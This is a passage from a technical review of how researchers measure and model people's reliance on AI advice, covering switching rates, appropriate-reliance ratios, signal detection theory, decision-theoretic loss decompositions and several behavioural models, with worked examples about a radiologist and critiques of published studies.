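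However, a switching rate doesn't depend on whether the switches were right. If all 16 of the radiologist's switches had been to correct answers, she would have scored 86%. If she had instead switched her answer on all 8 X-rays where only she was right, and on 8 where only the AI was right, she would have scored 70%. Her switching rate would have been 52% in both cases.

The best switching rate also differs between people. If an AI is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the person's, it is right in 73% of its disagreements with someone who is 60% accurate alone, but in only 31% of those with someone who is 90% accurate. If both people switch half the time, the less accurate one probably switches too little and the more accurate one too much.

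*Knowing About Knowing* also uses accuracy after initial disagreement, which takes correctness into account. The radiologist scored 65% on this measure, but she would have scored 74% on the same X-rays by always following the AI. The measure should therefore be reported with that comparison. People may also have made some of their switches without any advice, just by reconsidering. A group that answers twice without seeing the AI's advice would show how common this is.

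### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}.$$

Suppose a person values a house at \$190,000, sees an AI's estimate of \$210,000 and settles on \$195,000. They have moved \$5,000 out of a possible \$20,000, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down.)

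The measure has several weaknesses:

- Because of the absolute values, a person who moves away from the advice, to \$185,000, also gets 0.25. Leaving out the absolute value signs gives −0.25, which is more informative.
- The weight is undefined if the advice equals the initial estimate, and erratic if they are close. Someone who moves from \$209,000 to \$212,000 after advice of \$210,000 gets a weight of 3.
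- An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone split the difference, or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it.

Like the switching rate, the weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was any good.

### The two "appropriate reliance" ratios

Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring reliance separately for right and wrong advice. Their method uses sequential advice and ignores items where the person and the AI already agreed. Two ratios remain:

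$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{items where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{items where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Perfect behaviour scores 100% on both ratios. Subtracting each ratio from 100% gives the under-reliance and over-reliance rates from the radiologist's first example (39% and 25%). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions but puts the first ratio's name on both equations, so readers should check the labels when copying the formulas.

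The ratios are a clear improvement on agreement and switching rates, but researchers have to read them together. A person who follows all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who ignores all advice does the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a milder version of this trade-off. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. A researcher who looked only at relative AI reliance might have concluded that examples helped people rely on the AI appropriately.

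The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment with 200 participants. A null result on self-reliance can be hard to interpret because the ratio is often calculated from few items. It counts only items where the person is initially right and the AI is wrong. If the person is 70% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, that is 7% of items. In a session of 20 items, participants would have 1.4 such items on average, and about 23% of them would have none. Researchers can include more items that the AI gets wrong, but participants may then learn to distrust it.

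### From reliance to joint accuracy

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, can connect these ratios to joint accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice that contradicts the person's own answer:

- The hit rate, $H$, is how often the person adopts such advice when it is right.
- The false alarm rate, $F$, is how often the person adopts it when it is wrong.

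On two-option questions, $H$ is relative AI reliance, and $F$ is 100% minus relative self-reliance. If people never change an answer that the AI shares, and the two make errors independently, then

$$A_J = A_H A_{AI} + A_H(1 - A_{AI})(1 - F) + (1 - A_H)A_{AI}H.$$

The first term covers items that both the person and the AI got right. The second covers items where the person was right and rejected wrong advice, and the third covers items where the person was wrong and adopted correct advice.

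Berger and colleagues estimated, across ten datasets, that people adopted right contrary advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong contrary advice 80% of the time, so $H$ is 34% and $F$ is 20%. For a 70%-accurate person and an 80%-accurate AI,

$$A_J = 0.56 + 0.14 \times 0.8 + 0.24 \times 0.34 = 0.754.$$

The person gains about 5 points from the advice but finishes almost 5 points below the AI.

To find what it would take to beat the AI, compare the pair with someone who always follows it. The pair gains an item whenever the person rightly rejects advice, and loses one whenever they wrongly reject it. The gains must be larger:

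$$A_H(1 - A_{AI})(1 - F) > (1 - A_H)A_{AI}(1 - H).$$

Solving for the hit rate gives

$$H > 1 - \frac{A_H(1 - A_{AI})(1 - F)}{(1 - A_H)A_{AI}} = 1 - \frac{0.112}{0.24} \approx 53\%.$$

So this person would have to adopt correct contrary advice more than 53% of the time, instead of 34%, without adopting wrong advice more often. To beat their own unaided accuracy, they would only need a hit rate above about 12% at the same false alarm rate.

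Real errors usually overlap, but the formula needs independence only to calculate how often each kind of disagreement occurs. With a four-cell table, we can use the measured opportunity $\Omega$ (only the person is right) and risk $R$ (only the AI is right):

$$A_J = A_H + R\,H - \Omega F.$$

For the radiologist, this is 70 + 14 − 2 = 82%, as before. To match the AI's accuracy, she would have needed to adopt correct advice on 17 of the 23 X-rays, or 74%, while still rejecting 6 of the 8 wrong suggestions.

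### Discernment and leaning

A low hit rate can have two causes. The person may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or may be reluctant to change their mind whatever the advice. Signal detection theory separates them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For example, $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. The first quantity, $d'$, measures advice discernment, and is zero if the person adopts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, $c$, measures a general leaning. It is positive for someone who leans against advice and negative for someone who leans towards it.

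Rates of 34% and 20% give $d' = 0.43$ and $c = 0.63$, which means poor discernment and a clear tendency to reject advice. The table shows how changing each value would affect the same 70%-accurate person with the same 80%-accurate AI.

| | $d'$ | $c$ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| No leaning | 0.43 | 0 | 58% | 42% | 78.2% |
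| Best leaning for this discernment | 0.43 | −1.26 | 93% | 85% | 80.4% |
| Better discernment, original leaning | 1.50 | 0.63 | 55% | 8% | 82.0% |

Persuading this person to follow more advice could add 5 points, but the person would have to accept nearly all of the AI's suggestions, and the pair would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points. In the last row, the person is just as reluctant to follow advice, but better discernment puts the pair 2 points above the AI.

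If an experiment reports only an overall score, readers can confuse these two routes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the increase in how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The explanations seem to have raised the score by making people follow the AI more, without clearly improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

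The best leaning also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example above, items where only the AI is right are more common than items where only the person is right (24% to 14%), so it is better to lean towards advice. If adopting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, it would be better to lean against it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. In that paper, a hit means correcting an AI's error, so $d'$ keeps its meaning but $c$ has the opposite sign.

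The same work describes a correction for small samples. If a person adopts none of 8 wrong suggestions, the false alarm rate is 0 and $z$ is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total gives 0.5/9, or about 6%, which makes $z$ finite. The estimate is still rough with so few items, so it is better to combine several sets.

Advice discernment measured by $d'$ in this way includes confidence discrimination, so a high score does not prove that the person can spot the AI's mistakes. The hit rate comes from items the person first got wrong, and the false alarm rate from items they first got right. Someone who knows nothing about the AI and switches whenever they feel unsure will have a positive $d'$ if they feel unsure more often when they are wrong.

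### Judging reliance by what the person could have known

All the measures of reliance so far depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such measures can lead to contradictory conclusions.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-option cases, and a person accepts 90% of its recommendations but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. They accept 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and reject 8 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 74%. Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting wrong recommendations, and by that definition it is the main problem, because it accounts for 18 of the 26 mistakes. Yet the person would have scored 80% by accepting everything, so they should have relied on the AI more. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published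 work, where human-AI pairs do worse than the AI alone but researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

Their solution is to compare people with the same kind of ideal decision-maker that they use to value complementary information, who here chooses between the person's answer and the AI's without knowing which is right. The framework uses four scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of always following the person and always following the AI.
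- The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who must switch to the AI as often as the real person did.
- The behavioural score is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the rational benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

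In the earlier example, the radiologist felt sure on 9 of her 31 disagreements with the AI and was right on 6 of those 9. On the other 22, the AI was right 20 times.

| | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Rational benchmark: switch on all 22 unsure cases | 88 |
| Rational baseline: always follow the AI | 85 |
| Constrained benchmark: switch on 16 of the unsure cases | 83.1 |
| Her actual score | 82 |

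She lost 4.9 points by switching too rarely and 1.1 by switching on the wrong cases. The ideal switching rate is 22 out of 31, or 71%, and hers was 52%, so in this framework she under-relied on the AI. The losses are about 1.6 and 0.4 when divided by the 3-point gap between benchmark and baseline. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

The split depends on what information the ideal decision-maker has. If every case is different, a computer can match each case to its known outcome, and the estimated benchmark rises to the oracle's 93%. The radiologist's losses would then be 7 points from reliance and 4 from discrimination. Guo and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the result on data not used in the fit. Their published figures use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound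 supported the same conclusions.

They reanalysed three experiments, and reached a different diagnosis for each.

Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews was a poor test of complementarity because the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers. People did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of important words. Guo and colleagues attribute this to lower discrimination loss and suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI would do better than they would. This is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review.

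The second was the law-school-test task from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People switched somewhat more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The human-AI pairs beat both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but achieved only a small part of the available gain. If this analysis is right, teaching people how far to trust the AI in general would have helped much less than showing them which answers to doubt.

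In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction first and those who answered first. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, opposing differences that the accuracy comparison had not shown.

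The framework requires more data and modelling than a pair of ratios, and it assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's, which rules out compromises between numerical estimates. Discrimination loss also combines two failures, misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own. But where the data allow it, this seems the best approach for deciding what to fix, because it expresses both losses as reductions in accuracy.

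### How much overriding is too much

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) ask which levels of reliance allow complementarity. Because they use concurrent advice, they measure the share of all the AI's recommendations that match the final decision. They call this "adherence", but it is the same measure as agreement.

For two-option questions, their result follows from a simple count. If an AI is 90% accurate, at most 10% of cases contain a mistake to correct. A person who overrides 25% of its recommendations must therefore override right advice on at least 15% of cases, and loses at least 5 points overall. In general, a person can beat the AI only if they override less than twice its error rate, so complementarity is impossible when

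$$\text{adherence} < 2A_{AI} - 100\%.$$

The threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 60% at 80% accuracy and 80% at 90%, so people have less room to disagree with a more accurate AI. Passing the threshold does not guarantee that the pair will outperform the AI. In the example with a hit rate of 34%, the person's final decisions match the 80%-accurate AI's on 73% of questions, which is above the 60% threshold, but the pair's accuracy is only 75%.

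Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person who overrides the AI at random can't be expected to beat it, however often they follow its advice. The same holds in the switching model when people adopt right and wrong advice equally often, because joint accuracy then lies between the person's and the AI's.

With two options, adherence and the two accuracies are enough to recover how often the person followed right advice:

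$$\text{share of cases with right advice followed} = \frac{\text{adherence} + A_{AI} + A_J - 1}{2}.$$

For the radiologist, this gives (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.82 − 1)/2, or 76%, which matches the 62 X-rays that both got right plus her 14 good switches. Separating the 62 from the 14 requires her unaided answers.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, $Q$, for how good reliance is at a given level of adherence. It is 0 at the worst accuracy possible for that level and 1 at the best. They recommend it for comparing studies, but the score that random overriding would produce varies between studies. $Q$ was 0.29 with static explanations in an experiment on interactive explanations, and 0.53 without explanations in a study of fairness. Based on the published figures, random overriding would have scored about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second. Participants therefore did slightly worse than chance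 in the first study and modestly better in the second, and part of the gap between the two scores reflects the different chance levels. Anyone using $Q$ should report the chance level with it.

### What researchers use

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis counted how many of the 22 experiments used each measure.

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
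| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switching rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 5 |

Twenty of the experiments also used questionnaires or ratings. The review's list does not include signal detection theory's measures of sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$). More experiments measured over-reliance than under-reliance. This imbalance is worrying because anything that makes people ignore the AI reduces over-reliance, whether or not their decisions improve.

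Measures with the same name can also differ. The radiologist's over-reliance was 25% under one of the schemes compared earlier and 60% under the other. The formula in the review's appendix divides her 2 bad switches by all 31 disagreements, which gives 6%. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing eight counts, one for each combination of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. On two-option questions, readers can then calculate every measure in the table.

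## Inferring reliance from skill and confidence

With concurrent advice, researchers never see people's first answers, so they cannot count how many people switched. Suppose 100 people see a question together with the AI's correct answer, and 63 of them give that answer. If only 27 would have got it right alone, about 36 of the other 73 adopted the AI's answer, a switching rate of 49%. If 55 would have got it right alone, only 8 of the other 45 switched, or 18%. The final answers are the same in both cases, so inferring reliance also requires an estimate of how people would have done without help.

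### A model of switching

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, get that estimate by having people work on some items with the AI and on others without it. Each item appears without the AI for some people and with it for others. The method has four steps:

1. From the unaided answers, estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty with item response theory, and fit the model of confidence described earlier.
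2. For each item that a person answered with the AI's help, predict the chance $\theta$ that they would have been right alone, and how confident they would have been.
3. Assume that people keep an answer that matches the AI's. If their answer would have differed, they switch to the AI's with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keep their own.
4. Find the values of $\alpha$ that best explain the final answers.

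The switching probability depends on the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four bands) and which of three AI systems the person works with. Tejeda and colleagues estimate a separate value for each combination instead of assuming a particular curve. Each person works with only one system and so has 12 switching probabilities. A hierarchical model pulls these towards the group's averages because each person's 192 assisted answers provide an average of only 16 per combination, and those where the person and the AI already agree give no information about switching.

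Few people reported medium confidence, so the researchers required switching to change in a consistent direction from low to high confidence. Anyone reusing the method needs to take care with this constraint, because the appendix says switching increases with the person's confidence, while the reported result is that it decreases.

The appendix also describes using each person's most likely unaided answer in the last step as if it had been observed. With 16 possible answers, someone with a 27% chance of being right has only about a 5% chance of giving any particular wrong answer. Their most likely answer is therefore the right one, even though they would usually be wrong. Averaging over all the answers they might have given avoids this problem.

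### From switching to accuracy

That average gives simple formulas. When the AI is right, the person ends up right if they would have been right alone, or if they would have been wrong and switch:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{AI right}) = \theta + (1-\theta)\alpha.$$

When the AI is wrong, they end up right only if they would have been right alone and do not switch:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{AI wrong}) = \theta(1-\alpha).$$

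The radiologist with ability 1 had a 27% chance of reading an X-ray of difficulty 2 correctly. If her switching probability is one half, her chance rises to $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.5$, or about 63%, when the AI is right, and falls to $0.27 \times 0.5$, or about 13%, when the AI is wrong.

If the AI is right on a share $q$ of items like this one, the two cases combine into

$$q\,[\theta + (1-\theta)\alpha] + (1-q)\,\theta(1-\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha q.$$

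With $q$ at 80%, her expected accuracy is halfway between 27% and 80%, or about 53%. She would do best to always switch on such items. In general, the best switching probability is 1 when the AI is more likely to be right than the person, and 0 when it is less likely. Tejeda and colleagues also found only these extremes when they searched for the best policies by computer. In most situations people switch only some of the time, so they lose accuracy even when they usually make the better choice.

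### The image experiment

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on photographs of everyday things, such as dogs, chairs and trucks, distorted by eight levels of noise. People sorted them into 16 categories. Sixty people had concurrent advice, in blocks of 48 images with the AI and 16 without, and another 75 had sequential advice on every image. The display shaded each category according to the probability the AI gave it. Everyone learned the right answer after each image.

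The researchers trained an image-recognition network for different lengths of time to produce three classifiers. Classifier A was less accurate than the average person, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate.

| People's accuracy with the AI | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent advice | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Sequential advice | 56% | 61% | 65% |

The timing of the advice did not clearly affect accuracy. With classifiers B and C, people did about as well as the AI alone. With classifier A, they did better than they had alone, even though the AI was less accurate than they were. Tejeda and colleagues call all of these results complementarity because they count ties with the better party, but people with advice clearly did better than both the AI alone and people alone only with classifier A.

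The sequential group's first answers showed when people switched, so their data could be used to check the model. The model inferred a pattern of switching in the concurrent group that matched the one observed in the sequential group, with some differences in size. In both groups, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had a more accurate classifier. The requirement on the direction of switching limited which patterns the model could infer, so the sequential data are better evidence that unsure people switch more. Because the groups contained different people, the comparison supports the model's average estimates but not its estimates for individuals.

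People could gain by switching selectively. When people using classifier C had low confidence on the noisier images, the classifier had high confidence 36% of the time. The figure was only 14% on the clearer images, because the ones that were hard for people were usually hard for the classifier too.

Tejeda and colleagues also found that people's average policies ranked in or near the top 10% of randomly generated ones. A policy can rank that high without being close to the best possible. If the 12 combinations of confidence affected accuracy equally, a random policy would fall, on average, halfway between the worst possible policy and the best, and a policy only about 61% of the way up would be in the top 10%. Most random policies are also poor, since they are as likely to follow an unsure AI as a confident one. The result shows that people used the two kinds of confidence sensibly, but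 they could still have been some way from the best policy.

The conditions also favoured them. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they probably had a good sense of when they were unsure. Feedback on every image let them learn how accurate the AI was and what its shading meant. A physician, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers also found that people could override the AI's mistakes, but their study used the same kind of task, with noisy images.

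The model does not account for learning, so it uses the same switching probabilities from the first image to the last. It spreads wrong answers evenly over the other categories, although people are more likely to confuse a car with a truck than with an elephant. It also assumes that people bring the same skill to an item whether or not they can see the AI's answer. If they look less carefully when they can see it, the model will overestimate how well they would have done alone and misjudge how often they switched. Data from the sequential design can't rule this out, because people in that design answer before they see the advice.

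### Weighing costs and benefits

Other models describe why someone accepts advice in more detail. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, assume that people estimate the chance $c$ that the recommendation is right and then compare the expected payoffs. If a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$, the payoffs on a two-option task are

$$u_{accept} = c - \beta(1-c), \qquad u_{reject} = (1-c) - \beta c.$$

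People do not always choose the better option, so the model makes acceptance more likely as its advantage grows:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta(u_{accept} - u_{reject})}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta(1+\beta)(2c-1)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the person's sensitivity to the difference in payoffs.

Suppose a loan officer is 70% confident that a loan is safe, and an AI is 80% confident that it is risky. By the officer's own judgement, the AI has a 30% chance of being right. Averaging that with the AI's 80% confidence gives $c = 0.55$. If $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, the chance of accepting the recommendation is 60%. If the officer instead combines the two estimates with Bayes' rule, as if they were independent evidence, $c$ is 0.63 and the chance of accepting is 74%.

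Wang and colleagues searched a range of such models using loan-risk decisions made without feedback during the task. The best models included the person's own judgement both in estimating the payoffs and in choosing an action. People also tended to distort the probabilities. When the stakes were higher, they lowered their estimate of the AI's chance of being right and relied more on their own judgement. The payoff formula alone would not predict this. For the loan officer who averages, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 increases the chance of accepting from 60% to 69%, so any fall in reliance must come from a change in the person's beliefs.

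### Trust that changes over time

In a task with feedback, reliance can change after each success or mistake. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describe this with a hidden Markov model, in which each person is in one of three unobserved states and can move between them after each decision. They call the states low, medium and high trust. The model gives the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving between states, and of following the AI in each state.

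In an invented example, people follow the AI 30% of the time in the low state, 60% in the medium state and 90% in the high state. Someone with a 20% chance of being in the low state, 50% of being in the medium state and 30% of being in the high state has a 63% chance of following the AI's next recommendation. If they follow it, the high state becomes more likely, and the estimated chance of following again rises to 70%. If the advice then turns out to be wrong, which moves many people to a lower state, the estimate for the next decision might fall to 58%.

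Li and colleagues collected 20 decisions from each of 245 people, who guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other. The hidden Markov model predicted the decisions of people left out of the fit better than all the alternatives did. In the model, feedback both moves people between states and directly affects their next decision, and removing either effect made the predictions clearly worse.

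However, the comparison put the cost-benefit approach at a disadvantage, because the version tested estimated the AI's chance of being right only from its past accuracy. It left out the person's own judgement, which Wang and colleagues had found to matter.

The hidden states may also not represent trust. Li and colleagues measure reliance by agreement with the recommendation, so the states may partly reflect people's own views of the task. People in the low state were also 19 percentage points more likely to stay there after following correct advice than after following wrong advice, even though correct advice should increase trust. The model may still be useful for predicting behaviour, but showing that its states correspond to an attitude would require a questionnaire.

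### Advice that changes how people weigh the evidence

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) starts from a model of how people weigh the features of a case without AI advice. Advice then increases or decreases those weights. For example, suppose someone's log-odds that a patient has diabetes are −0.4, so they would say no on their own. The AI predicts yes with 90% confidence. If the fitted effect of that advice adds 0.9, the log-odds become 0.5 and the model predicts that the person will say yes.

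The same approach can describe other kinds of help. For sequential advice, the model has one adjustment for advice that agrees with the person's first answer and another for advice that contradicts it. If the AI highlights important features without recommending an answer, the model gives those features more influence.

Li and colleagues tested this with 202 people, who each used six features to judge whether 30 patients had diabetes. The AI was 87% accurate. They fitted the models to half of each person's decisions and used them to predict the other half.

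| Model | Concurrent advice | Sequential advice | Highlighted features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge model | 80.0% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Best standard machine-learning model | 76.8% | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| Cost-benefit model | 73.9% | – | – |

The nudge model did clearly better than the standard models with concurrent advice, slightly better with sequential advice, and slightly worse when people saw only the highlights. Some of its advantage came from data on the 53 people who worked without the AI, which showed how people generally weigh the features. The standard models learned each person's behaviour from about 15 decisions. A regression that pooled data across people would have been a fairer comparison.

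The model applies advice through an adjustment that multiplies the patient's features, which range from 0 to 1. Advice about a patient whose features are all near 0 therefore has almost no effect, however confident the AI is.

### Different types of people

All these models can be misleading if they describe an average person who does not exist. If half the people in a group always follow the AI and half never do, a single switching probability of 50% matches the group's average but does not describe any of its members.

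Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, instead assume that decisions come from several types of decision-maker. Each type has its own way of judging cases unaided, its own perceived penalty for mistakes and its own sensitivity to payoffs. The model estimates how likely each type is to have produced a given decision, so one person can behave like different types on different tasks. Lu and colleagues report that the model consistently predicted decisions better than the alternatives they tested. The approach is most useful when people differ sharply, but describing several types takes more data than describing one.

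The choice between these approaches depends mainly on the available data and on what the model is for.

| Model | When it suits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Measuring reliance on concurrent advice | Unaided and assisted answers to the same items, with confidence |
| Cost-benefit | Predicting the effect of stakes or of displayed AI confidence | The person's judgement and confidence, the AI's confidence, the payoffs |
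| Hidden Markov | Following changes in reliance over a session with feedback | A sequence of decisions from each person, with the outcome of each |
| Nudge | Comparing forms of help on cases with a few recorded features | Unaided decisions from similar people, and some assisted ones from each person |
| Mixture of types | Groups whose members respond to advice very differently | Many final decisions, with the AI's recommendation and confidence |

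The switching model seems the best starting point for measuring how much people rely on an AI that shows its answer immediately, because its main quantity has a clear meaning and researchers can check it with a sequential experiment. The published scores do not show which model predicts best, because the experiments used different tasks and held out different data. Overlapping groups of researchers at Purdue University developed the cost-benefit, hidden Markov, nudge and mixture models and ran most of the comparisons themselves.

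### When the help is a conversation

A switching probability applies when the AI gives one answer and the person adopts or rejects it. But someone chatting with an AI may receive several answers, ask for an explanation or get help with one step of a problem. The AI's responses also depend on what the person asks.

The model by Riedl and Weidmann with separate abilities for working alone and with AI avoids having to define a switch. For person $i$ and question $j$, the log-odds of a right answer are

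$$a_i - d_j \ \text{ alone}, \qquad a'_i - d'_j \ \text{ with the AI},$$

where $a'_i$ and $d'_j$ are the person's ability and the question's difficulty when the AI is available. Someone with $a_i = 0.5$ on a question with $d_j = 1$ has a 38% chance alone. If $a'_i = 1.5$ and $d'_j = 0.8$, the chance with the AI is 67%. The difference includes everything that happened in the conversation, from copying an answer to working out a new one.

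The data contain 11,008 answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71% correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. A second calculation from the same analysis gave smaller net gains of about 20 and 13 points. Either way, the 32-point difference between the AIs alone shrank to less than 10 points when people worked with them.

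The two abilities are only moderately correlated, and a model with both predicted held-out answers better than a model with only one. The difference in total log probability was 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference is spread over thousands of answers, so the probability that the model with both abilities assigned to each answer people gave was, on average, at most about 1% higher.

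For a subset of people who answered before opening the chat, Riedl and Weidmann also examined disagreements directly. They added relative self-reliance to relative AI reliance. Someone who pays no attention to which side is right scores 1, however often they switch. Participants scored 1.47 (95% interval 1.42 to 1.53), so they could tell to some extent when to change their minds. The radiologist in the earlier example scored 0.61 + 0.75, or 1.36.

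### Conversation compared with one-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann then analysed the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which the AI gave fixed recommendations that people could not question. When the AI was right, pairs did 6 to 25 points better than people alone, depending on the task. They did worse on all 23 questions where it was wrong, by 11 to 14 points on average.

The analysis also weakens the original finding that pairs outscored both the human and the AI working alone on the law-school-test task. That task had only 20 questions. After allowing for the chance that other questions would have given a different result, Riedl and Weidmann estimate the pairs' advantage over the better of the two at 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The advantage remained on the other two tasks, which involved judging reviews.

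In the chat data, by contrast, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The gain was 0.80 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to 69%. On questions the AI could solve, the gain was 1.40, enough to raise 50% to 80%. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that conversation helps people in ways beyond letting them copy the AI's answers.

It probably can, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. A question counted as unsolvable if the AI was right in half or fewer of its tests. An AI that is right 40% of the time on such a question can still help someone who is right 25% of the time by giving them its answer. In the one-way data, the AI had given everyone the same wrong answer, so copying it could only do harm.

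A more detailed analysis, using 50 AI attempts at each question, handles this better. Where the person and the AI were both likely to be wrong, pairs were 4.6 points more accurate than whichever of the two was better on that question (interval 0.9 to 8.1). Choosing well between two answers could produce this gain. Only people with above-average skill at working with the AI beat the oracle, by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5). This is the study's best evidence that some pairs solved problems neither member would have solved alone, but the interval nearly reaches zero.

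The study has other limits:

- Both AIs date from 2024. Current models would answer many of these questions correctly, which leaves less for the person to add, so the size of the gains probably does not carry over.
- Multiple-choice scores cannot go above 100%, so skilled people had less room to improve. This may be part of the reason why the gains were largest for weaker people.
- Everyone worked alone first. However, data from people who completed two rounds alone before using the AI suggested slight fatigue in the second round and no learning, so the order may have made the AI's benefit look a little too small.
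- Each person worked with only one AI, so the data cannot show whether someone who works well with one model also works well with another.

### Testing predictions on new data

A model of reliance can fit past decisions well and still be wrong about why people made them. The first check is whether it can predict answers left out of the fit. Which answers to leave out depends on how the model will be used. Tejeda and colleagues held out random answers, which tests predictions for people and items already in the data. Their model reproduced the main trends but somewhat underpredicted how much the AI helped. A hospital that wants predictions for newly hired radiologists should hold out all the answers from some people, as Li and colleagues did with the hidden Markov model. If new cases will keep arriving, it should hold out all the answers to some items.

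The model's score should also be compared with that of a simple rule. If people follow the AI on 80% of cases, a model that always predicts "follow" is 80% accurate but can't predict when they will refuse. With sequential advice, the simple rule predicts that everyone keeps their first answer. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what each person did, is more informative than accuracy because it distinguishes a 55% prediction from a 95% one.

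### Recovering known values

The second check is to see whether the method can find the right answer when the researcher knows it. This takes four steps:

1. Choose realistic values for abilities, difficulties and switching probabilities.
2. Simulate answers from them, with the same numbers of people, items and unaided trials as in the real experiment.
3. Fit the model to the simulated answers.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

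If the estimates are biased, or their 95% intervals contain the true value much less than 95% of the time, the experiment needs more data or a simpler model. It is best to run this test before collecting data. Tejeda and colleagues do not report one, although their comparison with the sequential group partly makes up for its absence.

A rough calculation can show where there will be too little data. Suppose the true switching probability is 50%, the AI is right, and each estimate uses 100 assisted answers. The third column gives the standard error if the researcher knows people's exact chance of answering correctly without help. The last column gives the estimated switching probability if the researcher overestimates that chance by 5 percentage points.

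| Chance of being right alone | Chance of being right with the AI | Standard error of switching | Estimate with a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 63% | 7 points | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 15 points | 33% |

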